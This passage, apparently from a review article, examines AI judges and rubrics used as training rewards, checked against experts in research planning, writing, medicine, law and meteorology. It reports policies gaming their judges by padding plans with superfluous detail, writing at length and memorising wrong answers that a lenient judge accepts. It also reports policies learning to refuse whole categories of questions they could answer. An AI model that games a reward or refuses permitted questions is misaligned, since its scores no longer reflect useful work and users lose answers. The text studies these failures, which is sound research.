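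The judges did worse on individual rubric items, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.25. They agreed with the experts at least 89% of the time when most experts considered an item unsatisfied, but only 22–49% of the time when most considered it satisfied. The experts were told to be strict, but usually accepted an item if the plan addressed it at all. Since training compares plans for the same goal, the judges' greater strictness does harm only if they are stricter on some kinds of good plan than on others.

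None of these figures cover the frozen Qwen model, whose grades were the training reward. We therefore know that experts liked the result, but not how well Qwen's grades agreed with theirs.

AI judges can still disagree when people write the rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports with rubrics that experienced AI researchers had designed. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

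The expert study covered only machine learning. For medical papers and recent preprints in other sciences, training raised the share of rubric items satisfied, as graded by the three large models. When these models compared plans directly, Claude chose the trained model's plan for only about 29% of goals in both sets, while GPT-5 and Gemini chose it for more than half. Without expert judgments on these goals, we can't tell which models were right.

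### Length limits and the choice of a stopping point

In early runs, the plans became much longer during training. A longer plan is more likely to mention something relevant to each rubric item, and AI judges tend to favour length anyway. The 750-word limit kept the policy from including everything, though it could reason at greater length before writing the final plan. The limit did not restrict how many experiments a plan could propose, which may be one reason the plans became more complicated.

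The limit did not prevent over-optimisation. The Qwen judge's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about step 120 Claude's scores no longer followed them. Goel and colleagues found that later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the smaller judge's scores. They used the model from step 100 for the expert study.

The two judges also disagreed about cost and effort. Qwen rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude's ratings. But Claude was also the judge that agreed least with the experts' overall preferences, so its scores may not be reliable for choosing when to stop training. Experts rated no plans from later in training, so we don't know when, or whether, their scores would have started to fall.

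### Rubrics optimised to favour expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to write better prose. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a well-written computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the replacement against the original. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which judged it. When they scored the sections with rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the model's version won every time.

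Training a policy on such verdicts would not teach it to write like an expert. Li and colleagues therefore searched for rubrics under which the expert's version would rank higher. They call their method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics.

1. A model reads a paper with one section missing and writes a rubric for that section, following a general set of instructions.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's original section and a model's replacement.
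3. Another model, the optimiser, sees the average gap between the two scores and the cases in which the model won. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour.
4. After several rewrites, the researchers keep the best instructions and train the policy with the rubrics they produce.
5. The researchers repeat the search against the newly trained policy, until the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

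The search needs few examples. In a first test, the researchers used four sections from each of eight papers and checked the results on five other papers. On those five, the experts' sections rose from an average score of 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's sections fell by more, from 7.6 to 2.7.

The first rubrics were long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so sections that summarised the whole paper scored well and experts lost marks for leaving things out. Later rubrics rewarded keeping to the section's purpose, selecting what matters and being concise.

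### Scores after each round of training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They created three sets of rubrics, used the first two for training and kept the third for testing. GPT-5.6 gave the test scores below, on a scale that sets the experts' own sections at 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
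| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round, the policy scored above the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but much worse than before on the second set and no better on the third. Its improvement had not carried over to the other criteria. After the second round, it made its first real gain on the third set, which it never trained on. That set was a demanding test because the optimiser had designed it to expose the policy's remaining faults.

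The researchers rank writers by their lowest score across the three sets, which puts the trained policy first with 9.6. On the third set alone, the trained policy ties with Claude Opus 5.5. The second set also ranks the untrained policy, Claude and GPT-5.6 above the experts. The researchers optimised that set against the policy after one round of training, and it seems to describe that policy's faults rather than a general difference between expert and model writing.

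The team also ran one round of training on each of two other tasks. On continuing stories by well-regarded authors, the policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every other model tested. On writing sections of Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Both tests used the same kind of rubric as training, but a different judge.

### The strength of the judge and the quality of the examples

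A good rubric does not help much if the judge can't apply it. Li and colleagues had four models use the optimised rubrics to compare experts' writing with that of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored Muse Spark's writing higher by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia articles. The other three judges scored the experts higher on both, and all four scored the experts higher on papers.

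Qwen3.5-27B therefore could not have served as its own judge for stories, whereas Qwen3-30B served as its own judge for research plans with some success. A likely reason is that the two tasks use different kinds of criteria. A weak judge can check whether a plan includes a control experiment, but may not be able to tell whether a simile suits an author's style.

The researchers suspect that a weak policy or judge also explains the small gains on Wikipedia articles. Missing knowledge is another possible cause, because the policy received only the article's title and a section heading, and it could not learn missing facts from a reward for good articles.

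As optimisers, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics that favoured experts, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to. This makes the rule for ending the process less reliable, because failing to find a gap may only mean that the optimiser is too weak.

To test the effect of the human examples, the researchers sorted papers by writing quality and compared each group with GPT-5.6. Under the optimised rubrics, the best-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than the model, the middle group 0.95 higher and the worst 0.37 higher. The optimiser would have little to learn from poor examples.

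### Comparisons by human readers

The only human evaluations of the trained policies were two small studies in which the researchers themselves were the readers. In the first, they compared replacement sections for their own papers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons, mainly because the untrained policy included too much of the rest of the paper. In the second, they preferred the trained policy's story continuations in 19 of 20 comparisons.

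These margins are too large to be chance, and the researchers are experts on their own papers. But they also developed the method and knew what its rubrics rewarded, so they may have looked for the same qualities, which other readers might have weighed differently. Both studies compared the trained policy with the untrained one. This supports the view that training improved the writing, but it doesn't show that the optimised rubrics worked better than ordinary ones, or that the policy wrote as well as an expert or a leading model.

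### Expert work as evidence of quality

Both methods assume that a criterion drawn from expert work describes good work. A rubric for research plans may instead describe one paper's solution. In the rubric above, the items on trial and error and on comparing successive versions look like parts of a particular method. A plan to learn from ordinary use of the tools might work just as well but would lose up to 0.2 of its reward.

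Goel and colleagues told the model that wrote the rubrics to leave out minor details of the paper's solution, because other solutions might be valid. They also had the experts rate the rubric items, and the experts considered 84% at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. They judged the other 16%, or one or two items in a typical rubric, to be optional, irrelevant or even harmful. Rating the existing items also can't show what a rubric leaves out.

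Rubrics can favour the expert more when the rubric writer has seen the expert's solution. Li and colleagues normally showed the rubric writer only the rest of the paper. When they also showed it the expert's section, the expert's average lead over the model on held-out papers rose from 1.79 to 2.49 points, with GPT-5.6 as the judge. They acknowledge that such rubrics are biased towards the original. The rubrics for research plans came from complete papers, so they could have a similar bias.

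For writing, a rubric might instead reward signs that a human wrote the text. The researchers told the optimiser to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but it may not have done so. The gap was larger for better-written papers, which is stronger evidence. Humans wrote all of the papers, so a rubric that only detected human authorship should have favoured better- and worse-written ones about equally. A stylistic habit more common in good papers could still produce the same pattern.

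The work also makes a more basic assumption, that the experts' sections were better than the models'. The researchers chose respected sources, including prize-winning authors and Wikipedia articles that had passed a quality review, but did not ask readers to compare the originals with the models' versions. When the first judges preferred the models' sections, the researchers treated this as the judges' mistake. That is plausible, but an optimiser set to favour one side will search for criteria that favour it whether or not it is better.

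The trained policy's stories suggest that it did pick up some habits of style. Its average sentence length rose from 13 words before training to 27 after, well past the human authors' 17. Its use of semicolons rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per 100 words, also well past the human authors' 0.91. However, its stories had fewer paragraphs after training, even though the human authors had used more than the untrained policy did.

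Li and colleagues then added a second reward, calculated by a program, for matching the human text on such features. Average sentence length fell to 20 words and semicolon use to 0.93 per 100 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the second reward, so the judge's scores on the rubric did not reflect these changes.

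## AI judges checked against doctors, legal experts and meteorologists

The rubrics for research plans and papers came from experts' published work. In medicine, law and weather forecasting, researchers have also had professionals and an AI judge rate the same material. The professionals often disagreed with one another, so it matters which of them the AI judge agrees with, and how closely.

### Criteria written by physicians

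HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well models answer health questions. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it, and each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric written by physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation. Models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to expose models' weaknesses produced others. A grader model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and those decisions determine the answer's score.

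Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation, but a subset called HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 high-impact criteria that had been validated several times (*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning*, 2026). Having experts write the criteria seems to be worth the effort. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark on which judges were about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria than with model-written ones.

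OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with those of doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. That standard can be easy to meet when doctors often disagree. In ER-Reason, an emergency medicine study cited in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning*, physicians gave exactly the same score for the final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. Those scores had several levels, which makes exact agreement harder than on a yes-or-no criterion.

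OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than physicians who wrote their own answers. However, GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own, and doctors don't normally write to satisfy a long list of criteria. The result is good evidence that the models covered the criteria more fully, but weaker evidence that another doctor would prefer their advice.

A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask in their work. Its 525 cases also have individual rubrics from physicians, and its score adjusts for answer length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). At least three physicians reviewed each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to answers that fall below a minimum coverage level set with physicians'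 help. It pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a small judge model that physicians supervised.

### The same medical rubrics with different judges

Developers can use medical rubrics for training as well as for tests like HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and reported a substantial improvement on HealthBench over rewards based on a simple rating scale. The judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall rating, rather than marking each criterion separately as in the research-plan experiment.

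In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept Gunjal's medical rubrics and changed only the judge. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately with each of five judges and tested the resulting models on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench. The untrained model scored 25.7 out of 100. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge raised the score to 29.6, and training with GPT-4o-mini raised it to 33.9, about twice the gain.

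GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, which could have favoured policies that had learned to get high scores from it. The researchers therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, regrade the same answers. The table shows results for four of the five judges and for GPT-4o, which the researchers tested separately.

| Judge in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
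| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 |

Changing the grader affected the standing of the two GPT judges, although Liu and colleagues describe the rankings as similar. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek were level under the first grader, but DeepSeek led by more than two points under the second. GPT-4o dropped from near the top to almost level with the worst judge. The choice of training judge made a difference under both graders, but the best judge was not the same.

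Some of the differences come from how strictly the judges apply a rubric, and a lenient judge can reward answers that violate essential criteria. One question in the training logs was whether anyone may overrule a child who refuses to give bone marrow to save her mother. The rubric's essential criteria included a clear statement that nobody should. The policy argued that overruling her could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek judge gave it 1.96. In runs that paired these two judges, they disagreed widely on about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in nearly all of those cases.

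Scores on medical emergencies also fell, which the average score did not show. The untrained model scored 38.1 on 132 emergency conversations, and all seven trained policies that the researchers broke down by category scored 1.1 to 6.3 points lower. The smaller drops could be chance, and the seven results are not independent because they share a starting model and a set of questions. Still, a doctor's opinion of the trained policies would be most useful in this category.

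Answer length also affects the scores. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 32.2 when it could write at length. When the researchers limited answers to about 1,000 tokens on a smaller set of questions, 97% of its answers reached the limit and it scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6. Adding a length penalty during training with GPT-4o-mini as judge cut the average answer length by more than half and slightly raised the score on the same smaller set.

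Combining judges helped only under some conditions. Averaging the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a score of 30.7, between the two judges' individual scores. When the researchers ignored the 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most, the score rose to 34.7. Their best policy, at 36.4, used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, dropped answers on which the two strongly disagreed, and gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. The researchers acknowledge that dropping these answers could discard cases where one judge correctly spots a danger the other misses.

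The margins make these comparisons look more certain than they are. For medicine, the confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between repeated training runs. On a validation set, a slightly stricter threshold for dropping answers lowered the best method's score from 36.5 to 23.5, and a slightly looser one lowered it to 33.7. Stricter filtering may remove that much useful feedback, or scores may vary a lot from run to run.

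Liu and colleagues report no physician ratings of any trained policy, and Gunjal and colleagues also used a model to grade HealthBench answers. OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 against doctors does not establish how well the smaller GPT-4o-mini grades. Physicians' views enter these HealthBench results through the written criteria, and models judge whether an answer meets those criteria.

### Three legal experts and 200 criminal cases

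Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict prison sentences in Chinese criminal cases. In one case, Deng took 50,000 yuan from a buyer for timber he did not own. He confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness. National law sets the sentencing range for fraud involving a "huge" amount, but a provincial guideline in Hunan counts 50,000 yuan as huge. The court sentenced Deng to three years.

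The policy searches statutes, guidelines and earlier cases, lists the factors that bear on the sentence, and then predicts its length. Its reward is

R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P

where O is 1 if the prediction falls in the correct one of ten ranges and 0 otherwise, and P is a judge's rating of the listed factors, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The judge, Qwen3-32B, considers whether the facts of the case support the factors. This second part is meant to stop the policy from earning the full reward for a correct sentence with bad reasoning.

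To test the judge, the researchers had three legal experts from leading law schools independently rate the policy's list of factors for each of 200 cases, from 1 to 10. The median of the three ratings became the reference score. The table shows how closely three models' ratings correlated with these scores.

| Raters | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.637 | 0.643 | 0.590 |
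| Qwen3-32B | 0.587 | 0.554 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.297 |

Qwen3-32B is probably further from the experts than it appears, because the models are compared with the experts' combined score, while the experts are presumably compared with one another. A combined score is easier to match, as in the examples from the opening section. If it behaves like an average and each pair of experts correlates at 0.637, a judge that correlates at 0.587 with the average of three experts would correlate at only about 0.51 with any one of them. The gap between the judge and an expert would then be about 0.13, not 0.05.

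The study also rated only one list per case, so we don't know how often Qwen3-32B would rank several lists for the same case in the experts' order, as training requires. The experts' guidelines included a penalty for missing factors, but the judge's prompt lists penalties only for unsupported or contradictory ones, so a policy could gain reward by leaving out anything doubtful.

There is some evidence that the judge's ratings helped. On a test set of 1,698 cases, the policy predicted the correct range more often with the ratings in its reward than without them at all five checkpoints during training. At the last checkpoint, it was correct in 38.4% of cases with the ratings and 36.2% without them. Predictions were scored against the sentence that a court imposed, so no AI judge's preference could inflate the result. But the experts did not compare the policy's reasoning, which the judge had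 rated, before and after training.

### Agreement among AI judges on legal answers

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used AI judges in place of legal raters. They wanted reward models that give higher scores to answers supported by the legal texts supplied with a question, or to admissions of ignorance when those texts don't contain the answer.

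The study started with 100 questions that experts had written about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of passages, three of which lacked the passage needed to answer it, and each of four models wrote one answer per set. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled all 2,400 answers for whether the model had attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it matched the expert's reference answer, and whether it included every essential condition or exception. A fixed rule used these labels to form 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

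When other AI judges repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the pairs kept their order and 1.2% were reversed. The preferences therefore depend little on which of these judges is used, but lawyers might still order the pairs differently.

AI judges learn from similar texts and can make the same mistakes. If they all accept a summary of a legal rule that leaves out an exception, they will agree on a label that a criminal lawyer would reject. Similarly, people overturned many unanimous AI verdicts on the proofs that Yang and colleagues audited.

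Experts wrote the questions and reference answers, so the correctness labels have some basis in legal expertise. Completeness depends more on the AI judge, which has to decide which conditions are essential. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether jurors must be excused after seeing publicity about a trial. The preferred answer is no, because the trial judge can usually deal with any prejudice by instructing the jury. A bare "no" is correct but incomplete. Lawyers could disagree about how much more an answer needs, and agreement among the AI judges can't show how much lawyers would require.

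In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compare AI judges of a coaching chatbot for dental hygiene students with one another, but only to decide which judges experts should check. One judge flagged facts as invented that no other judge did, and without an expert there is no way to tell whether it was mistaken or the others missed the problem. They propose a final stage, not yet carried out, in which experts grade the chatbot's answers without seeing the judges' scores. A judge passes if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

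### Three meteorologists and 100 claims

In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to write weather reports for the United States. Each model uses software tools to examine atmospheric data, then writes a forecast for the coming days. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the forecast with the National Weather Service report issued for the same date.

The reward combines two scores. One is a rating against six criteria, such as whether the report identifies the main hazards. The other, Discussion F1, compares individual claims. The judge splits both reports into claims and decides whether the other report supports each claim, refutes it or does neither, in which case the claim is neutral. Two fractions follow from these labels:

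- precision = supported claims in the policy's report / (supported + refuted claims in it)
- recall = supported claims in the official report / all claims in it

F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. If the official report supports four of the policy's claims and refutes one, precision is 0.8. If the policy's report supports three of the ten official claims, recall is 0.3, and F1 is about 0.44. Neutral claims, which the official report neither supports nor refutes, don't affect precision, so the policy can add unsupported detail without lowering it.

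Three professional meteorologists labelled 100 claims using the judge's definitions, without knowing which reports a model had written. The table compares each pair of raters, with kappa correcting for chance agreement.

| Raters | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS and expert 1 | 37% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS and expert 2 | 63% | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS and expert 3 | 57% | 0.23 |
| Experts 1 and 2 | 48% | 0.22 |
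| Experts 1 and 3 | 46% | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 57% | 0.31 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the AI judge agrees with the meteorologists about as well as they agree with one another. The average kappas support this, at 0.22 between the judge and the meteorologists and 0.25 among the meteorologists. But 100 claims are too few for a precise comparison. Each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, and the uncertainty is larger still because the claims came from only five forecasting tasks. The judge could be somewhat better or considerably worse than a fourth meteorologist.

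The averages also combine very different results. GPT-OSS agreed with expert 2 more closely than either of the other meteorologists did, but its kappa with expert 1 was less than half the kappa between expert 1 and either of the other meteorologists.

The judge and an expert gave opposite labels, one "supported" and the other "refuted", on 4–8% of claims, compared with 10–14% between two experts. However, a cautious judge will contradict people less often, and one that labelled every claim neutral would never contradict anyone. GPT-OSS was the strictest of the three judges tested. The difference between "supported" and "neutral" still matters for training, because it changes recall.

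Mistral Small might have been a better judge than GPT-OSS, since its kappa against the experts' majority label was 0.43, compared with 0.33 for GPT-OSS. A majority vote of all three AI judges did no better than Mistral Small alone. The researchers chose GPT-OSS for training because its strict labels seemed a demanding test.

The judge, GPT-OSS, could miss a false claim when the same sentence also contained correct ones. One policy's report described much of the South as stable and largely dry, although the official forecast warned of severe storms in the Southeast. GPT-OSS marked that claim as refuted. The report's last sentence repeated the mistake alongside several correct statements, and GPT-OSS marked the whole sentence as supported. Mistral split the sentence and rejected the false part.

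Three AI judges gave two scores each, and training raised the larger policy's average across all six from 0.506 to 0.571. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much more general model, averaged 0.556. But one of the judges was also used in training. Without its two scores, the trained policy averages 0.714 and GPT-5.6 Luna averages 0.718, so the policy no longer leads. It still scores higher than the untrained model under the other two judges.

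The meteorologists checked only the labels on claims. They did not check the ratings on the six criteria, which made up between 54% and 71% of the combined score during training, and they did not compare whole reports. Yu and colleagues call expert preferences over complete reports an important next step.

### Whose judgement to imitate when experts disagree

Experts 1 and 2 gave the same label on only 48% of the weather claims, so no judge can agree closely with both. The developer has to decide what the judge should predict.

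Many developers combine experts' ratings by taking the majority or the average, and the choice can change what a policy learns. Suppose three doctors rate one answer 8, 8 and 2, and another 7, 7 and 7. The majority rule, used in the sentencing study, gives the first answer 8 and the second 7, so training favours the first. Averaging lowers the first answer's score to 6, so training favours the second. If the doctor who gave the 2 had noticed a dangerous drug interaction, the average would at least reflect the objection, whereas the majority score would not. The majority would be the better guide if that doctor had misread the answer.

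Average ratings are misleading when experts belong to opposing schools of thought. If half rate a treatment plan 9 and half rate it 1, the average is 5, which matches no expert's opinion. A policy trained on such averages might learn to write cautious plans that both sides find tolerable, even though each side knows of a plan it considers better.

Imitating one school gives the judge a consistent standard, and sometimes there is good reason to choose a particular school. A court in Hunan has to use Hunan's threshold for fraud. Medical advice also depends on the local health system, which is why *ClinConsensus* uses criteria suited to Chinese practice. Liu and colleagues cite Japanese research in which many HealthBench criteria needed adapting for Japan. In such cases, averaging standards across countries would produce one that doesn't apply in any of them.

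More expert ratings help if experts disagree mostly because of random mistakes, which cancel out. If they disagree because of lasting differences of opinion, more ratings only measure the split more precisely. Asking the same experts to rate some items again, without seeing their earlier answers, would help distinguish the two causes, but neither the legal nor the weather study reports doing this.

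Disagreement among experts doesn't explain all of a judge's errors, however. The three legal experts' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.64. If they differed only through independent random errors around a shared opinion, a judge whose ratings matched that opinion exactly would correlate at about 0.92 with the experts' average. Qwen3-32B's correlation was 0.59, so under that assumption it had plenty of room to improve.

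## What a trained model inherits from its judge's mistakes

A trained model picks up only some of its judge's mistakes. To find out which ones, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. Across 814 training runs, they scored the answers with an answer key, various AI judges, or graders whose errors they had planted by hand.

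### A reward for saying "I don't know"

The policy receives a reward of 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects, and 0.5 for "I don't know". An answer with a 70% chance of acceptance earns 0.7 on average, so answering is better than abstaining, but if the chance is 30%, abstaining is better. With an accurate grader, the policy should learn to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

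The researchers trained the policy in each run on 750 questions from one of three public datasets and tested it on about 750 others. Most judges saw only the question and the answer, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. On PopQA, one of the datasets, a Qwen judge with 9 billion parameters and the usual threshold of 0.5 accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including a third to a half of the wrong ones. Policies trained with it answered almost everything. The researchers therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. For the Qwen judge grading Llama, the 35% setting required a probability above 0.98.

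A judge this strict has to reject many correct answers. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the correct ones. Llama was correct 83% of the time on PopQA, so any judge that accepts 35% of its answers rejects at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the correct ones. Judges with the same acceptance rate can still differ in which correct answers they reject.

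### Verdicts on single answers

A policy memorises wrong answers that a lenient judge rewards, but mostly for the questions it trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with three points on new questions. Another grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, which left the policy no pattern to learn. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new ones, the same as chance.

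A lenient judge still does harm, because the policy never learns when to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the Qwen judge at its usual threshold, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

Trained models hardly inherit their grader's correct knowledge either. Yue and Vance tested three well-informed graders: the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that could see the reference answer. They compared the resulting policies with a simple baseline in which the untrained model sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they agreed least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. On a 0-to-100 scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 above, but both of these differences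 could be due to chance.

These averages could have hidden larger gains and losses, so the researchers also followed individual questions. Per 100 new questions, the policies corrected 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers and changed 1.1 to 1.5 right answers to wrong ones. Training causes some of these changes even when the grader supplies no facts. After subtracting those, the grader's knowledge accounted for 0.4 to 1.2 corrected answers per 100 questions. Training can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives, and the grader is absent when the policy answers a new question. The policy mainly learns to use its own confidence, so that it can decide in one attempt what previously took 32 samples.

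Mistakes about the form of an answer are an exception. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, because a policy can write at length on any question.

### Doubts about a kind of question

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 attempts. After training with the Qwen judge at the 35% setting, it answered "I don't know". It did the same for Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but still gave the capital of Kazakhstan.

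Yue and Vance tested this on 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training, it refused to name 98% of those former capitals, but only 1% of the present-day ones.

The training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. They fell below its acceptance threshold, which was above 98%, though it did not rate them as wrong. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic.

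The judges' strictness explains part of the loss. The researchers trained policies with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, until the policies abstained as often as those trained by the strict judges. Llama then refused 50% of the questions about former capitals, and Qwen refused 19%. With the four judges tested at the 35% setting, Llama refused 89–98% and Qwen refused 53–82%.

To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed copy of another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12. The table shows the share of known former capitals that each policy then refused, averaged over two runs.

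| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

A repeat of the test on Llama used a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The three runs ranged from 0% to 13% in the first case and from 79% to 100% in the second.

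The policies also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. One judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policies it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

When the researchers blocked Llama from writing "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. Training had changed whether Llama answered but had left its knowledge mostly intact.

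### A loss that averages hide

Accuracy and abstention rates do not reveal this loss. At the 35% setting, policies trained by judges declined to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. The judges shifted refusals from some kinds of question to others without increasing the total.

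A developer could easily choose a setting that causes the problem. When the Qwen and Mistral judges accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama scored 81 to 82 points on new questions, about the same as at the usual threshold, with only a third as many wrong answers. But it refused 42% of the former capitals after training with one judge and 38% with the other, whereas it lost only 4–5% with equally strict random rejections. Individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%, so the size of the loss at this setting is hard to predict.

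In a set of 2,569 new questions, Yue and Vance found the same problem with those asking which country something is in. Llama had answered some of these correctly almost every time before training. Policies trained by strict judges refused 83% of them, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

An answer key can cause similar damage. On NQ-open, another of the datasets, the key marked 37–39% of the right answers wrong because it listed too few acceptable wordings. These errors occurred across all kinds of question, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions.

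### From capitals to expert judgement

These results come from a recent preprint on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in smaller models. The answers were a few words long and were checked against an answer key or by Claude Sonnet, which was also one of the graders under test. Crowd workers agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on 93% of the items they could settle, but no subject experts took part. The researchers wrote the list of former states after noticing that judges rejected such answers, so it shows how severe a loss can be, not how common such losses are.

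We don't yet know whether the effect extends to longer writing. Yue and Vance tried to test this with requests that a model could answer or refuse, but they trained no policy because the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category. A policy that writes medical advice or research plans usually can't earn half a point for abstaining, but it might avoid the kinds of advice or plans that its judge marks down. These experiments do not test that possibility.

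### Two judges with the same agreement

The experiments show why an overall agreement figure can mislead. Suppose an expert marks 1,000 answers and accepts 800, of which 40 are about former states. Two judges reject every answer the expert rejects, but each also wrongly rejects 40 of the 800, so both agree with the expert on 96% of the answers. Judge A's errors are spread evenly over all topics, while 36 of Judge B's are about former states.

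| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert | 96% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Right answers about former states rejected | 2 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Average reward for such an answer | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The policy gets more reward for answering questions about former states under judge A, but more for refusing them all under judge B. Even a judge that wrongly rejected 160 right answers, spread evenly, would do less damage here than judge B. It would agree with the expert only 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, but a right answer about a former state would still get an average reward of 0.80.

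An expert who checked judge A's or judge B's verdicts on 100 random answers would find about four errors, and might not notice what judge B's errors had in common. The pattern would be obvious if the expert checked ten correct answers about former states, because judge B would reject about nine of them.

Yue and Vance recommend a similar check before training. The developer has the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then counts the rejections for each kind of question. The check still depends on choosing the right categories. For example, the judges rejected only 18% of Llama's most confident right answers about capitals in general, because most of those questions were about familiar countries.

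### Scattered and systematic errors

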